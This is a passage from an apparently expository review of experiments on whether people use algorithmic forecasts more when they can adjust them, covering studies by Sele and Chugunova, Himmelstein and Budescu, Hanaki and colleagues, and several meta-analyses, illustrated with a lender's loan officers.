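In the online experiment, letting people change the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles raised uptake from 47% to 71%, but the group's forecasts overall were not detectably closer to the model's. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose people who reject the model make forecasts that are, on average, 15 percentiles away from the model's.

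- **No changes:** 53% reject the model and the rest adopt it exactly, so the average distance is 0.53 × 15 = 8.0 percentiles.
- **Changes up to 10:** 29% reject it and 71% move it by 5.0, so the average distance is 0.29 × 15 + 0.71 × 5.0 = 7.9.
- **Changes up to 2:** 32% reject it and 68% move it by 1.3, so the average distance is 0.32 × 15 + 0.68 × 1.3 = 5.7.

Nearly the same share of people choose each of the two adjustable versions, but how much they rely on the model differs considerably between them. With the wider limit, people who use the model only because they can adjust it give answers closer to the model's, but people who would have accepted its answers unchanged now alter them, which cancels the gain.

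The free-use group in the laboratory was the closest to ordinary decision support. Its members' final forecasts were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who never saw the model's forecasts. Seeing the forecasts closed about 56% of the gap, whereas people usually move 30 to 35% of the way towards advice. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because these participants saw the model's forecast before making their own and may have anchored on it. Loan officers are in the same position if the recommendation is already on the screen when they open a file.

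### Control against better results

People who value control may still give it up for a better result. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) measured this trade-off in three experiments with about 210 people each. Participants compared an algorithm with a human expert on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The algorithm and the expert were each described as either deciding automatically or giving advice and leaving the participant the final say. Each also offered either a high or a low benefit.

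In two experiments, participants made a choice about an investment with an expected return of 3% or 21%. The investment was imaginary in one experiment and used £1 of real money in the other. In the third experiment, the choice was about an imaginary dating service that matched people with 75% or 95% accuracy. The table shows how much of the variation in participants' answers each feature accounted for, first when the algorithm had it and then when the expert had it.

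| Experiment | Higher benefit (algorithm / expert) | Final say (algorithm / expert) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary investment | 25.5% / 20.1% | 1.4% / 2.0% |
| Investment of £1 | 24.8% / 21.4% | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| Imaginary dating service | 10.1% / 7.5% | 14.8% / 13.3% |

With real money the effect of control was not significant, while in dating it was larger than the effect of accuracy. People may care about control over their love lives and not over their savings, but the percentages also depend on the options that Schaap and colleagues chose. A return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%, and a smaller gap would have made control look more important. People also had little to control in the real investment, where they could only buy or abort, and the pound at stake was a gift from the experimenters.

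The most useful comparison for judging whether the preference for automated decisions carries over to decision support is between cases where people had equal control over the algorithm and the expert. In the dating experiment, the average answer was 3.11 when both would decide automatically and 3.10 when both would only advise, so participants leaned slightly towards the human both times. In the imaginary investment, giving people the final say over the algorithm moved answers 0.50 points towards it, and giving them the final say over the expert moved answers 0.67 points towards the expert. These effects would nearly cancel out if people had the final say over both. With about 50 people in each combination, these experiments could have missed a modest difference. But like the experiment with the past participant, they suggest that control makes people more willing to use any source and does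 little to change which one they prefer.

### Do binding choices understate willingness?

People are probably more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its answer, at least when the alternative is doing the job themselves. Among people who knew that a model was imperfect, between a third and a half accepted it when its answers were binding, and about 70 to 75% accepted it when they could make limited changes. A lender who asked its officers whether the model should replace their judgment would therefore probably underestimate how many would use it as support. The same inference does not extend to comparisons between an algorithm and another person, because a study that makes both of their answers binding makes people less willing to accept either.

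Most of these figures come from people who committed to using a model and could change its answers only within limits, whereas an officer with full authority makes no such commitment. The second-round choices in the experiment with 818 people suggest that this difference has little effect on uptake. Of those who had made limited changes, 53% chose to do so again, as did 51% of those who had made free changes.

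A more serious doubt is whether people have the aversion that control over the answer is supposed to cure. If people do not turn against an algorithm when it errs, they have less reluctance for a binding choice to exaggerate. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had participants manage flood defences for ten rounds. Participants forecast a river's level, then revised their forecast after advice from an "algorithm" or an "expert". The numbers were identical under both labels. Following the first piece of advice would cost participants 30% of their starting budget, but all the later advice was good.

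Leffrang and colleagues found no evidence for their prediction that the algorithm would lose more influence than the expert right after the mistake. Over the later rounds, participants increased their use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's. The final sample had only 87 people, and the formula for weight on advice counted moves away from the advice as moves towards it. Participants also saw the adviser's average error over 34 earlier periods, which may have helped them recognise the bad forecast as an exception.

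The two studies that Darrah and colleagues presented in 2026 support the same conclusion. Participants received feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect, which should have produced aversion. They still discounted its advice less than identical advice labeled as coming from a human.

These results conflict with a general claim that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err. They do not overturn the 2015 experiments, because participants in the later studies kept the final say and could ignore one bad forecast without giving up the next. That difference might explain the disagreement, which would support the idea that control matters. But the comparison and the outcome measure also changed. In 2015 most participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own, while the later studies gave participants advice from one source or another and measured how much weight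 they put on it.

A decisive test would show people the same mistakes and vary only whether they could change the algorithm's next answer. If control is the explanation, seeing mistakes should reduce use sharply when the answer is binding and much less when people can change it. Studies that offer only a binding choice would then most understate willingness to use a model as support among people who have seen it make mistakes, such as loan officers who have watched loans it approved default.

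## One task with and without the right to adjust

Most studies of control over an algorithm's answer ask people to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment. They leave open whether a preference for an algorithm over another person in automated decisions also holds in decision support. Testing this requires offering the same two sources twice, once with binding answers and once with answers people can change, as Sele and Chugunova (2024) did in *Putting a human in the loop*. They were also testing their own hypothesis about decision authority.

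### Two sources with almost the same answers

Sele and Chugunova borrowed their task from Dietvorst and colleagues: predicting American students' mathematics percentiles from nine facts. In autumn 2021, 292 people in Switzerland, with an average age of 24, made predictions for the same 20 students in the same order. The profiles came in four blocks of five. Before each block, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another participant. Chance decided which of two groups they belonged to:

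- **Delegation (108 people):** the estimate counted as the participant's own prediction, and nobody could change it.
- **Human in the loop (184 people):** the estimate appeared in the answer field as a recommendation, and the participant could submit it unchanged or alter it by any amount.

In the second group, a lottery overruled the participant's choice in 40% of blocks and supplied the other source. Participants knew this in advance, and the screen always showed them which source they were working with.

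The human estimates came from 200 Americans who had done the task in an earlier study. For each student, Sele and Chugunova picked a human estimate within two percentiles of the model's, so both sources gave almost the same answers. They explain in a blog post on the study that participants didn't know this. Participants read that each source was off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Based on those figures, someone who only wanted to be accurate had no reason to prefer either source. The descriptions differed slightly, because they said "thoughtful analysts" had developed the model and presented the other source as another participant.

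To reward accuracy, the experimenters drew one of the 20 predictions at random at the end and paid 15 Swiss francs if it was within 5 percentiles of the truth. The bonus fell by three francs for every further 5 percentiles and reached zero beyond 25. Participants got no feedback during the task, so they never saw either source make a mistake.

### Choosing between the model and another person

Participants in the delegation group chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When participants could adjust the recommendations, the share was 7 percentage points higher, about 73%. These are percentages of choices, and each person made four. However, the abstract of Sele and Chugunova's 2022 working paper gives the 66% as a share of participants.

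People therefore preferred the algorithm when its answers were binding, and their preference did not shrink when they could adjust those answers. A manager who knew only the first figure would have correctly predicted which source people would choose as decision support.

The 66% should be compared with the 88% who chose a model over another participant in the airline experiment by Logg and colleagues. Sele and Chugunova treat the 88% as a human-in-the-loop result when they compare it with their own, but the choice was binding, because the chosen estimate alone determined the bonus. The comparable figure for the 73% is the 75% who chose an algorithm as their adviser, also from Logg and colleagues.

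| Share choosing the algorithm over another participant | Binding answer | Participant keeps the final say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logg and colleagues | 88% (airline passengers) | 75% (weight from a photograph) |
| Sele and Chugunova | 66% (mathematics results) | 73% (mathematics results) |

The two figures in the first row come from different tasks and differently described algorithms, so they don't show that control makes the algorithm less popular. The task stays the same only in the second row. Sele and Chugunova suggest that the airline model's near-perfect performance may explain the gap between 88% and 66%. That seems doubtful, since the people choosing had no information about its performance. However, they had read that the model was "sophisticated", and nobody had told them that the other participant was just as accurate.

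Other researchers have also found that most people choose the algorithm when the choice is binding. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition describes a different experiment by Chugunova (*Dr. Marina Chugunova*), in which over 60% of participants preferred to have an algorithm decide rather than a human, although they rated the human's decisions more favourably afterwards.

### Why only seven points?

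Seven points is smaller than the 29 in Normann and colleagues' market game and the 23 in Bohlen and colleagues' bicycle experiment. But people who turned down the algorithm in those two experiments made the decision themselves, whereas those in Sele and Chugunova's delegation group handed it to a stranger. The delegation group had no control either way, so a wish for control gave them no reason to prefer either the algorithm or the stranger.

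Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, provide some support for this explanation. In one experiment on hiring and another on forecasting, they measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both outperformed them, but delegated more to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent aversion to algorithms may largely be a general preference for making one's own decisions. If so, the right to adjust should change how people rank sources very little, which fits the dating and investment experiments of Schaap and colleagues.

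On that view one might expect no increase at all, so it matters whether the seven points are real. Sele and Chugunova report a p-value of 0.01, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about one time in a hundred if the right to adjust had no effect. But a person's four choices are not four independent observations, because somebody who likes algorithms will tend to pick them every time. Treating the 432 choices in one group and the 736 in the other as independent gives almost exactly the reported p-value. The result is sensitive to that assumption:

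| Correlation among one person's choices | Approximate p-value |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (all choices independent) | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 1 (everyone repeats their first choice) | 0.21 |

Sele and Chugunova also find the difference in a regression that controls for the round and for participants' characteristics. These controls do not solve the problem unless the standard errors also account for repeated choices by the same participant.

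The evidence is firmer that the groups differed in the pattern of their choices. Sele and Chugunova trace most of the increase to people in the human-in-the-loop group who chose the algorithm all four times, and a test comparing the whole distribution of preferences gives a p-value below 0.001. The right to adjust may have caused this difference, but the lottery may have too. Participants in the delegation group who were curious about both sources, or didn't want to rely on just one, had to choose the human now and then. In the human-in-the-loop group, such participants could choose the algorithm every time and still expect the lottery to give them the human in 40% of blocks. The lottery also made each choice matter less, because choosing the algorithm raised the chance of getting it only from 40% to 60%.

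The safest reading is that the right to adjust did not weaken the preference for the algorithm and may have strengthened it slightly. The evidence is mixed even for the larger effect on people who could otherwise decide for themselves. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) only partly replicated that effect in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* and reported problems with reproducibility.

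Experience could change these shares too. Participants in the market game made a new choice before each of five rounds and could see their profits between rounds. Adoption declined over time whether or not they could override the algorithm. Sele and Chugunova's participants saw no results between blocks, so their choices show what people want from a source before they can judge it by its results.

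### Confidence and opinions

People who could adjust the recommendations were more confident in the predictions they submitted, averaging 48 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 41 under delegation. Both groups were also more confident in the algorithm's recommendations (57) than in the human's (46), although they had read that the two were equally accurate. Sele and Chugunova asked about confidence only at the end, so the ratings may partly reflect participants justifying choices they had already made.

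When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the same people gave an average answer of 75, and more than 30% answered 100. This seems inconsistent with their choices, since they mostly let an algorithm decide when they had to pick who would. But the survey question was about decisions with legal or economic consequences for a person, whereas nothing happened to the American students if a prediction was wrong. A lender would expect resistance to the model or enthusiasm for it depending on whether they read only the survey answers or only the choices.

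### How people used the recommendations

Participants who could change the recommendations did so 63% of the time, even though the answer field already contained the recommendation and accepting it took no effort. They moved recommendations by an average of 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged ones as zero.

Participants were about equally likely to change a recommendation whether it came from the algorithm or the human. In the blog post, Sele and Chugunova write that participants were less likely to adjust algorithmic recommendations, but the published article reports no such difference. When participants changed a recommendation, they moved the algorithm's by about 10.5 percentiles and the human's by about 11.4. Across all recommendations, changed or not, the average was 6.7 for the algorithm and 7.1 for the human, a difference that could more easily be due to chance.

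These gaps are smaller than the two percentiles by which the recommendations could differ. If the human estimates were slightly less plausible for a few students, participants would have changed them more for that reason alone. This is therefore weak evidence that people followed the algorithm more closely, though it is consistent with the experiments of Logg and colleagues, in which people gave more weight to algorithmic advice.

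Algorithm appreciation is a better term for the smaller changes than automation bias, the term Sele and Chugunova use, because participants had no other information showing that a recommendation was wrong. Staying closer to the algorithm was not necessarily a mistake, since changes to the recommendations made predictions worse on average.

How much weight people gave the recommendations remains unknown. Calculating weight on advice requires a first estimate, and Sele and Chugunova did not ask for one. Suppose the model recommends the 60th percentile and a participant submits the 54th, a change of 6. What that change means depends on the prediction she would have made alone:

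| Her own prediction would have been | Weight on advice |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | (54 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.8 |
| 50 | (54 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 0.4 |
| 54 | (54 − 54) / (60 − 54) = 0 |

The same small change can come from someone who relied heavily on the model or from someone who ignored it. A participant who leaves the recommendation unchanged may also have deferred to the model or may have had the same number in mind.

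Researchers can sometimes measure reliance without a first estimate, by giving people different recommendations and checking how much of the difference reappears in their decisions. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), which studied choices of pension portfolios, found that about 28 to 40% of the difference reappeared. Sele and Chugunova could not use this method because everyone received nearly the same recommendation for each student. They also had no baseline for the group as a whole, because no one in the main experiment made predictions without help.

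Participants may also have stayed close to the recommendations partly because the answer was pre-filled. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* argues that when people only confirm or modify an assessment, without first making their own, it can act as an anchor that keeps their decision close to it. This would affect human and algorithmic recommendations alike, so it matters more for the size of the changes than for the comparison between the two sources.

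### Getting the source they had not chosen

The lottery makes this experiment especially useful for judging whether the findings apply to decision support. When people choose their own adviser, they sort themselves into groups, but here chance decided who got their preferred source. A participant who asked for a human and received the algorithm was much like a loan officer who would rather consult a colleague but is given a model's recommendation.

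Participants changed 62% of the recommendations from a source they had chosen and 65% of those from a source they had not. This difference could be due to chance and did not hold up in Sele and Chugunova's further analyses. They found no difference in the size of the changes or the accuracy of the predictions.

If people relied more on a source because they preferred it, they should have changed its recommendations less than those of an imposed source. About 73% of the chosen sources were algorithms, so about 73% of the imposed ones were humans. Because participants tended to change human recommendations slightly more, a simple comparison should have been biased towards larger changes for imposed sources, even if preference had no effect.

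This means the manager in the lender example can't assume that officers' preferences predict how they will use the model. Officers who would have chosen the model may not follow it more closely, or correct it better, than officers who have it imposed on them.

The comparison pools the human and the algorithm, so it tests whether getting one's preferred source matters. A stricter test would compare how supporters and sceptics of algorithms use the same algorithm. Participants' preferences may also have been mild, since a choice between two options doesn't measure how strongly a person feels. Those who didn't get their choice had lost a lottery that everyone knew about, which is easier to accept than being overruled. An officer who argued against buying the model and lost might treat its recommendations quite differently.

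### Did the changes make predictions worse?

Predictions in the delegation group missed the true result by 17.4 percentiles on average, compared with 18.0 in the human-in-the-loop group (p = 0.04). Since the recommendations were nearly the same, Sele and Chugunova attribute the difference to the changes people made. However, the lottery gave the human-in-the-loop group fewer of the algorithm's recommendations, about 55% against 66%. Even if every human estimate had been two percentiles worse than the model's, this could explain only about 0.2 percentiles of the 0.6-percentile difference.

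The loss is small. On the experiment's payment scale, 0.6 percentiles is worth roughly 0.36 francs, out of an average bonus of 6.10. It is also small compared with how much people moved the recommendations. The average movement of 6.9 percentiles consists of movement towards the true result and movement away from it, and the two must differ by 0.6:

towards + away = 6.9  
away − towards = 0.6

This gives 3.15 percentiles of movement towards the truth and 3.75 away from it, so about 54% of the movement was in the wrong direction. Changes in random directions would also go wrong slightly more than half the time, because some that start in the right direction overshoot the true result. Participants therefore seem to have had little idea whether a recommendation was too high or too low.

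That is hardly surprising, since the participants had the same nine facts as the model about students in a foreign school system. Sele and Chugunova accept that expertise and information may affect the result, but they point out that a person monitoring a model can have less information than it uses, unlike these participants, because a model may use more data than anyone could read.

Repeated measurement is less of a problem here than for the choice of source. Everyone in the delegation group submitted almost the same 20 numbers, so that group's average depends heavily on which students the experimenters selected and hardly at all on who took part. Twenty students is a small sample for estimating how much human changes reduce accuracy in general.

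Within the human-in-the-loop group, predictions based on the algorithm's recommendations were off by 18.3 percentiles, and those based on a human's were off by 17.7. Sele and Chugunova suggest that people may find algorithmic recommendations especially hard to correct, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it too is smaller than the permitted gap between the two sets of recommendations.

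### Large errors

Policies that require a human in the loop often assume that the human will step in when the algorithm is badly wrong. Sele and Chugunova examined this by comparing the worst quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, with the rest. Participants changed 60% of the worst recommendations and 64% of the others. When they made a change, they moved the worst recommendations by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. A recommendation 26 percentiles off would still be more than 16 off after a change of 9.6 in the right direction.

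Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake". The results support this, but participants had almost no way of knowing when to intervene. A model makes an error this large when a student does far better or worse than other students with a similar profile, and the profile may contain no sign of this. A loan officer would face the same problem with an applicant whose business fails because of an unforeseeable illness.

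If participants could not spot errors, we would expect them to change all recommendations equally often, so it is harder to explain why they changed the worst ones less often. Part of the reason may be that they were less inclined to change very low or very high recommendations, whatever their accuracy. The particular students may also have mattered. Everyone saw the same 20 profiles, so the worst quarter consists of about five students, and another five might have produced the opposite result. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger et al., 2026) also found, across ten datasets, that people do not distinguish well enough between correct and incorrect AI advice.

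### Is there a trade-off between uptake and accuracy?

Sele and Chugunova present their results as a trade-off in which human oversight increases the use of algorithms but makes decisions less accurate. Their experiment measured this loss of accuracy, but its design ruled out any gain in accuracy from switching to the algorithm, because the human's estimates were as good as the model's.

By a rough calculation, the right to adjust reduces overall error only if the human's estimates are much worse than the algorithm's. If that right moves 7% of choices from the human to the algorithm and adds 0.6 percentiles to the average error, the human's estimates must be more than 0.6 / 0.07, or about 8.6 percentiles, worse than the algorithm's for the extra uptake to outweigh the added error. Since the model's error is about 17.4, the human's would have to be above about 26. The calculation assumes that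 the uptake and the error added by adjustments would stay the same with such a poor alternative, which is unlikely.

The result was different when Dietvorst and colleagues let people choose between the model and their own forecasts. The right to adjust improved accuracy overall, because it led more people to use the model, and those people would have made worse forecasts alone. Whether a right to adjust helps a lender's decisions therefore depends a good deal on what its officers would do without it. If they would ignore the model and judge every file alone, the right to adjust may improve decisions overall. If the lender could have the model decide anyway, letting officers change its answers makes sense only if they know something the model does not.

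## Preferring a source of advice and using it: forecasting experiments

Sele and Chugunova used a lottery to decide which participants got the source they had asked for. Those who got it changed its recommendations about as often as the others changed the ones they received. Other researchers have used forecasting experiments to look for a link between preferring a source and using its advice. Participants in these experiments can name the adviser they prefer, make a forecast, read advice and revise the forecast, all on the same subject. Some experiments found a weak link and others found none.

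### Preferred advisers were no more persuasive

In two judge-advisor experiments, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, had people forecast geopolitical events in politics and economics and report which kind of adviser they preferred. Participants preferred humans for politics and algorithms for economics. In the second experiment, they preferred hybrid advice, which combines human and algorithmic forecasts, to either kind alone for both subjects.

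These preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. Whether people revised depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

The distance between advice and a forecaster's own estimate can matter more than the source of the advice. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a central bank will raise interest rates, and she prefers algorithms for economic questions. If an algorithm says 64% and she gives its advice a weight of 0.5, she moves 2 points. If an economist says 30% and she gives that a weight of 0.3, she moves 9 points. She gives the algorithm more weight because she prefers it, but the economist still changes her forecast more. Himmelstein and Budescu's result goes further than this example, because they detected no persuasive advantage for the preferred sources.

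A loan officer may say that the model is better at valuing machinery and his colleagues are better at judging business plans. On this evidence, the lender should not expect him to follow the model closely on machinery and ignore it on business plans.

Reporting a preference has no consequences for participants, however, and some may have had no firm opinion until they were asked. Having to act on a preference would be a stronger test.

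### When people choose whom to ask

*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* describes two 2025 experiments in which forecasters had to ask their preferred adviser for advice before deciding whether and how to revise their forecasts of geopolitical events. They tended to choose hybrid advisers when these were available. But they revised their forecasts in much the same way whichever source they had chosen, and having hybrid advice available did not make their forecasts more accurate.

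Letting people choose the source therefore did not restore the link between preferring a source and using its advice. But everyone who received advice in these experiments had picked its source. Those who picked a human may have trusted that human as much as others trusted their hybrid adviser, in which case both groups would be expected to revise their forecasts equally. Unlike Sele and Chugunova's lottery, these experiments can't show how people treat advice from a source they rejected.

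Charging for advice made people ask for it more selectively, and they gained more accuracy when they did ask. A price probably discourages people from requesting advice they don't need or would ignore.

Larger gains per consultation do not necessarily mean better decisions overall. Suppose consulting a model takes no effort, and loan officers consult it on 90 of 100 files, reducing their error by 2 points each time, for a total of 180. If consulting it took some effort, they might do so on only 40 files and reduce their error by 3 points each time, for a total of 120.

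### Why feedback seemed to have opposite effects

Preference and use can also respond differently to the same information. Studies of how feedback about outcomes affects people's attitude to algorithmic forecasts had reached opposite conclusions in two kinds of task. In cue-based tasks, people predict an outcome from several facts about a case, as when Dietvorst and colleagues' participants predicted students' results. In these tasks, people preferred algorithmic forecasts without feedback and human judgment with it. In time-series tasks, where people continue a sequence such as monthly sales, they preferred human judgment without feedback and algorithmic forecasts with it.

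Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the cue-based and time-series studies differed in method as well as task. The cue-based studies had asked people to choose between forecasts, while the time-series studies had given people advice and measured how they used it. In their first experiment, Harvey and De Baets kept the time-series task but asked participants to choose. Feedback then had the same effect as in the cue-based studies, which suggests that the type of task had not caused the conflict.

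Feedback can lower the share of people who choose an algorithm while raising the weight they give its advice. Imagine 100 loan officers who start out with different opinions of a model:

| | Officers who think the model beats them | Officers who think it does not | Share who would choose the model | Average weight on advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before feedback | 60 (weight 0.55) | 40 (weight 0.10) | 60% | 0.37 |
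| After feedback | 0 | 100 (weight 0.45) | 0% | 0.45 |

After a year of results, all the officers have concluded that the model is slightly less accurate than they are, so none of them would now let it decide in their place. But the 40 who used to dismiss it have learned that it is nearly as accurate as they are, so the group as a whole follows its advice more closely. A manager who asked them only whether the model should replace them would miss this change and think the year had gone badly.

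Harvey and De Baets did not show that this is what happened in the earlier studies. People choosing a forecast, unlike people taking advice, also see the alternatives side by side, must pick one rather than combine them, and may give up the final say. Any of these differences could have changed the effect of feedback.

In their second experiment, Harvey and De Baets found that telling people how accurate the algorithmic and human forecasts were could eliminate the effects of feedback, perhaps because people use feedback to work out which source is better. But people respond differently to the same record depending on whose it is. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of past results and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised people's expectations most when they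 thought the forecaster was human. If an officer and a model have equally good records, the officer's may therefore raise colleagues' expectations more.

### Paying for a forecast

The stock-market experiments by Hanaki and colleagues measured preference by how much participants would pay for advice. In the first, 311 students in Osaka saw charts of unnamed companies' share prices over 12 months and predicted each price 30 days ahead. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error reduced the score by one point. Participants made ten forecasts without help, then made the same ten again with the option to buy advice. Each participant was offered advice from only one source, which was either a machine-learning algorithm, the average forecast of 198 certified analysts, or the average forecast of 233 students. Participants did not know that others were offered different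 sources.

Before the second round, participants stated the most they would pay for a forecast, from 0 to 10 points. A computer then drew a random price for each question. Participants bought the forecast if their offer was at least as high as the price, and they paid the price drawn rather than their offer. Offering less than the forecast was worth to them would not have lowered the price, and they could have missed a forecast worth buying.

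| Source | Average offer (points) | Weight on advice | Gain in points between rounds, with advice | Gain after paying for advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | 4.97 | about 0.8 | 0.07 | −3.08 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | about 0.8 | 0.94 | −2.17 |
| Students | 3.02 | 0.57 | 1.21 | −1.43 |

Participants offered 18% more for the algorithm's forecasts than for the analysts', but relied on both to the same extent. The difference in offers is only weak evidence of a preference for the algorithm (p = 0.095). Hanaki and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration that participants would offer more for the analysts' forecasts.

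The comparison with students is clearer. Participants offered significantly less for students' forecasts and also gave them less weight, so preference and use agreed. It seems that a large difference in how people value two sources can affect how much they use them, even when a small difference does not. Himmelstein and Budescu's result therefore does not establish a general rule that opinions about a source never matter.

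Among people given the same source, those who offered more points for its advice did not rely on that advice more. However, people who offered little seldom saw any advice. Someone who offered 1 point would buy about one forecast in ten, and someone who offered 5 points would buy about half. Those who offered nothing never bought one, and they made up 6% of the algorithm group, 8% of the analyst group and 20% of the student group. The test therefore provides little evidence about how a loan officer who thinks a model is worthless would use its recommendation when it appears on his screen anyway.

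A weight of 0.8 is also unusually high for advice. Buyers had already decided the advice was worth something, and paying for it may have made them keener to use it. Predicting a share price from a chart is very hard, so participants may have had little faith in their own first answers.

Relying on the algorithm did not help participants. They gained 0.07 points between rounds on questions for which they bought its forecast, compared with 0.50 on questions for which they did not. Hanaki and colleagues calculated that the algorithm's advice was not worth buying at any price.

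Participants had read that the algorithm had learned from 20 years of share prices, but such flattering descriptions may not explain their offers. In the second experiment, detailed descriptions did not significantly raise offers for the algorithm or for experts. Participants changed their offers mainly when advice had improved their accuracy, and gave less weight to whether the improvement was worth the price.

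### Advice that already includes a human

A lender could have an analyst check a model's output before a loan officer sees it. In a judge-advisor experiment, *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from such human-in-the-loop systems with advice from algorithms and from human experts. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate, but did not use their advice more.

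Himmelstein and Budescu found the same gap with hybrid advice. But Cillo and colleagues also varied whether participants received explicit information about accuracy. That information increased the use of advice from every source, and people used more accurate sources more, whatever their type. Among people advised by the same kind of source, those who thought it more accurate used its advice more.

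Beliefs about accuracy therefore do seem to affect use, so it is puzzling that participants' higher expectations of combined systems did not. People may hold a general belief about a type of adviser, such as "systems with human oversight are usually better", too loosely to act on it, whereas "this system is off by 8% on average" tells them about the advice they are considering. It may also be that expected accuracy differed little between types of adviser compared with how much participants differed in their opinion of any one type. In either case, a lender would probably increase reliance more by giving officers the model's error rate than by telling them that an analyst had reviewed its output.

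### Why preference and use come apart

In many experiments that ask people to choose between two advisers, the label is almost the only difference they can base the choice on. When people receive a single piece of advice, they can also consider what it says, how far it is from their own answer and how confident the adviser is. A weak preference for one label could therefore decide which adviser they choose but have almost no effect on how much they revise their answer.

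The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation both when people could choose between two advisers and when they saw only one. In Hanaki and colleagues' study, each participant knew of only one source, yet the difference between algorithm and analysts was still somewhat larger in participants' offers than in their reliance. Seeing two sources side by side is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

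People who revise a forecast also have an opinion of their own to defend. If they think too highly of it, they will discount all advice, and the difference between a good adviser and a poor one will shrink. The formula for the most accurate weight, given earlier for independent errors, shows by how much. Suppose a loan officer believes that the model's valuations are typically off by €8,000 and a colleague's by €12,000:

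| What the officer believes about his own typical error | Weight on the model | Weight on the colleague | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €10,000 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| €4,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In both rows, he would pick the model if he had to choose one of the two advisers. But overconfidence in his own valuations halves the difference in how he uses their advice, and an experiment with few participants could easily miss the remaining difference.

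Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found this kind of overconfidence in a fact-checking task. People responded too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information rather than because they underestimated the AI. A lender whose officers are overconfident in this way might achieve more by showing them how often their own valuations are wrong than by persuading them that the model is good, which they may already believe.

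Revising an answer can also take more work, and be more embarrassing, than choosing an adviser. A loan officer who has written down his reasons for a refusal would have to rewrite them, and perhaps admit to a colleague that he had been wrong. He may therefore change his decision only if the advice gives him a strong reason to, and a mild preference for the model would not be enough. None of these experiments varied how laborious or embarrassing it was to revise an answer, so this remains a conjecture. It fits the heavy reliance on advice in the stock-market experiment, where participants had to enter a second forecast for every company anyway and were not asked to explain any changes.

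### Does the pattern hold beyond forecasting?

People may be more favourable to algorithms in forecasting than in most other fields. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, expressing each as Cohen's d, the difference between responses to AI and to humans divided by the standard deviation. People favoured AI (d = 0.27) when they considered it more capable than humans and saw no need for the decision to be tailored to an individual. In all other situations they favoured humans (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's summary of the research gives predicting a product's sales as an example of a task in which people tend to prefer AI.

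Even in favourable situations, the result of any one study is hard to predict. In an additional analysis, Qin and colleagues divided situations at the median ratings. The average effect in the favourable group was 0.20, but they estimated that 80% of comparable effects would fall between −0.26 and 0.66. A lender's officers could therefore still prefer a colleague even if their task met both conditions.

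Qin and colleagues separated attitudes from behaviour and found that appreciation of AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. In the forecasting experiments, people's opinions of AI were also more favourable than their actions. Qin and colleagues also found stronger appreciation when each participant saw only the AI or only the human, which fits poorly with the idea that side-by-side comparison inflates preferences for algorithms.

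*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* did not test whether it matters if the AI advises or decides. Its supplement lists the characteristics it compared, from the type of machine to a country's unemployment rate, and this distinction is not among them. Its data include both the advice experiments of Logg and colleagues and studies of machines making moral decisions, so its average of 0.27 can't show whether a preference found in automated decisions also holds in decision support.

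Li, Lai and Wang (2025) separated both pairs in *From Tools to Agents*. They pooled 287 results from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants and found a slight overall preference for humans (d = −0.15). Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a similar average of −0.21 in consumer research, but argued that resistance to AI is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

| Comparison in Li and colleagues | Difference in d, other characteristics held constant | p-value |
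| --- | --- | --- |
| AI that acts by itself, compared with AI that advises | −0.335 | < 0.001 |
| Behaviour, compared with attitudes | −0.266 | < 0.001 |
| Participants saw both AI and human, compared with only one | 0.009 | 0.90 |

The first row supports Chugunova and Sele's hypothesis that people accept algorithmic support more readily than algorithmic decisions. Without adjustment for other characteristics, the difference is −0.17. Since slightly more than half of the results concern AI that acts alone, this implies averages of very roughly −0.06 for advisory AI and −0.23 for AI that acts alone. People in these studies were therefore almost as willing to accept advice from an AI as from a human. But the studies also differed in ways that Li and colleagues could not code, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the AI's role.

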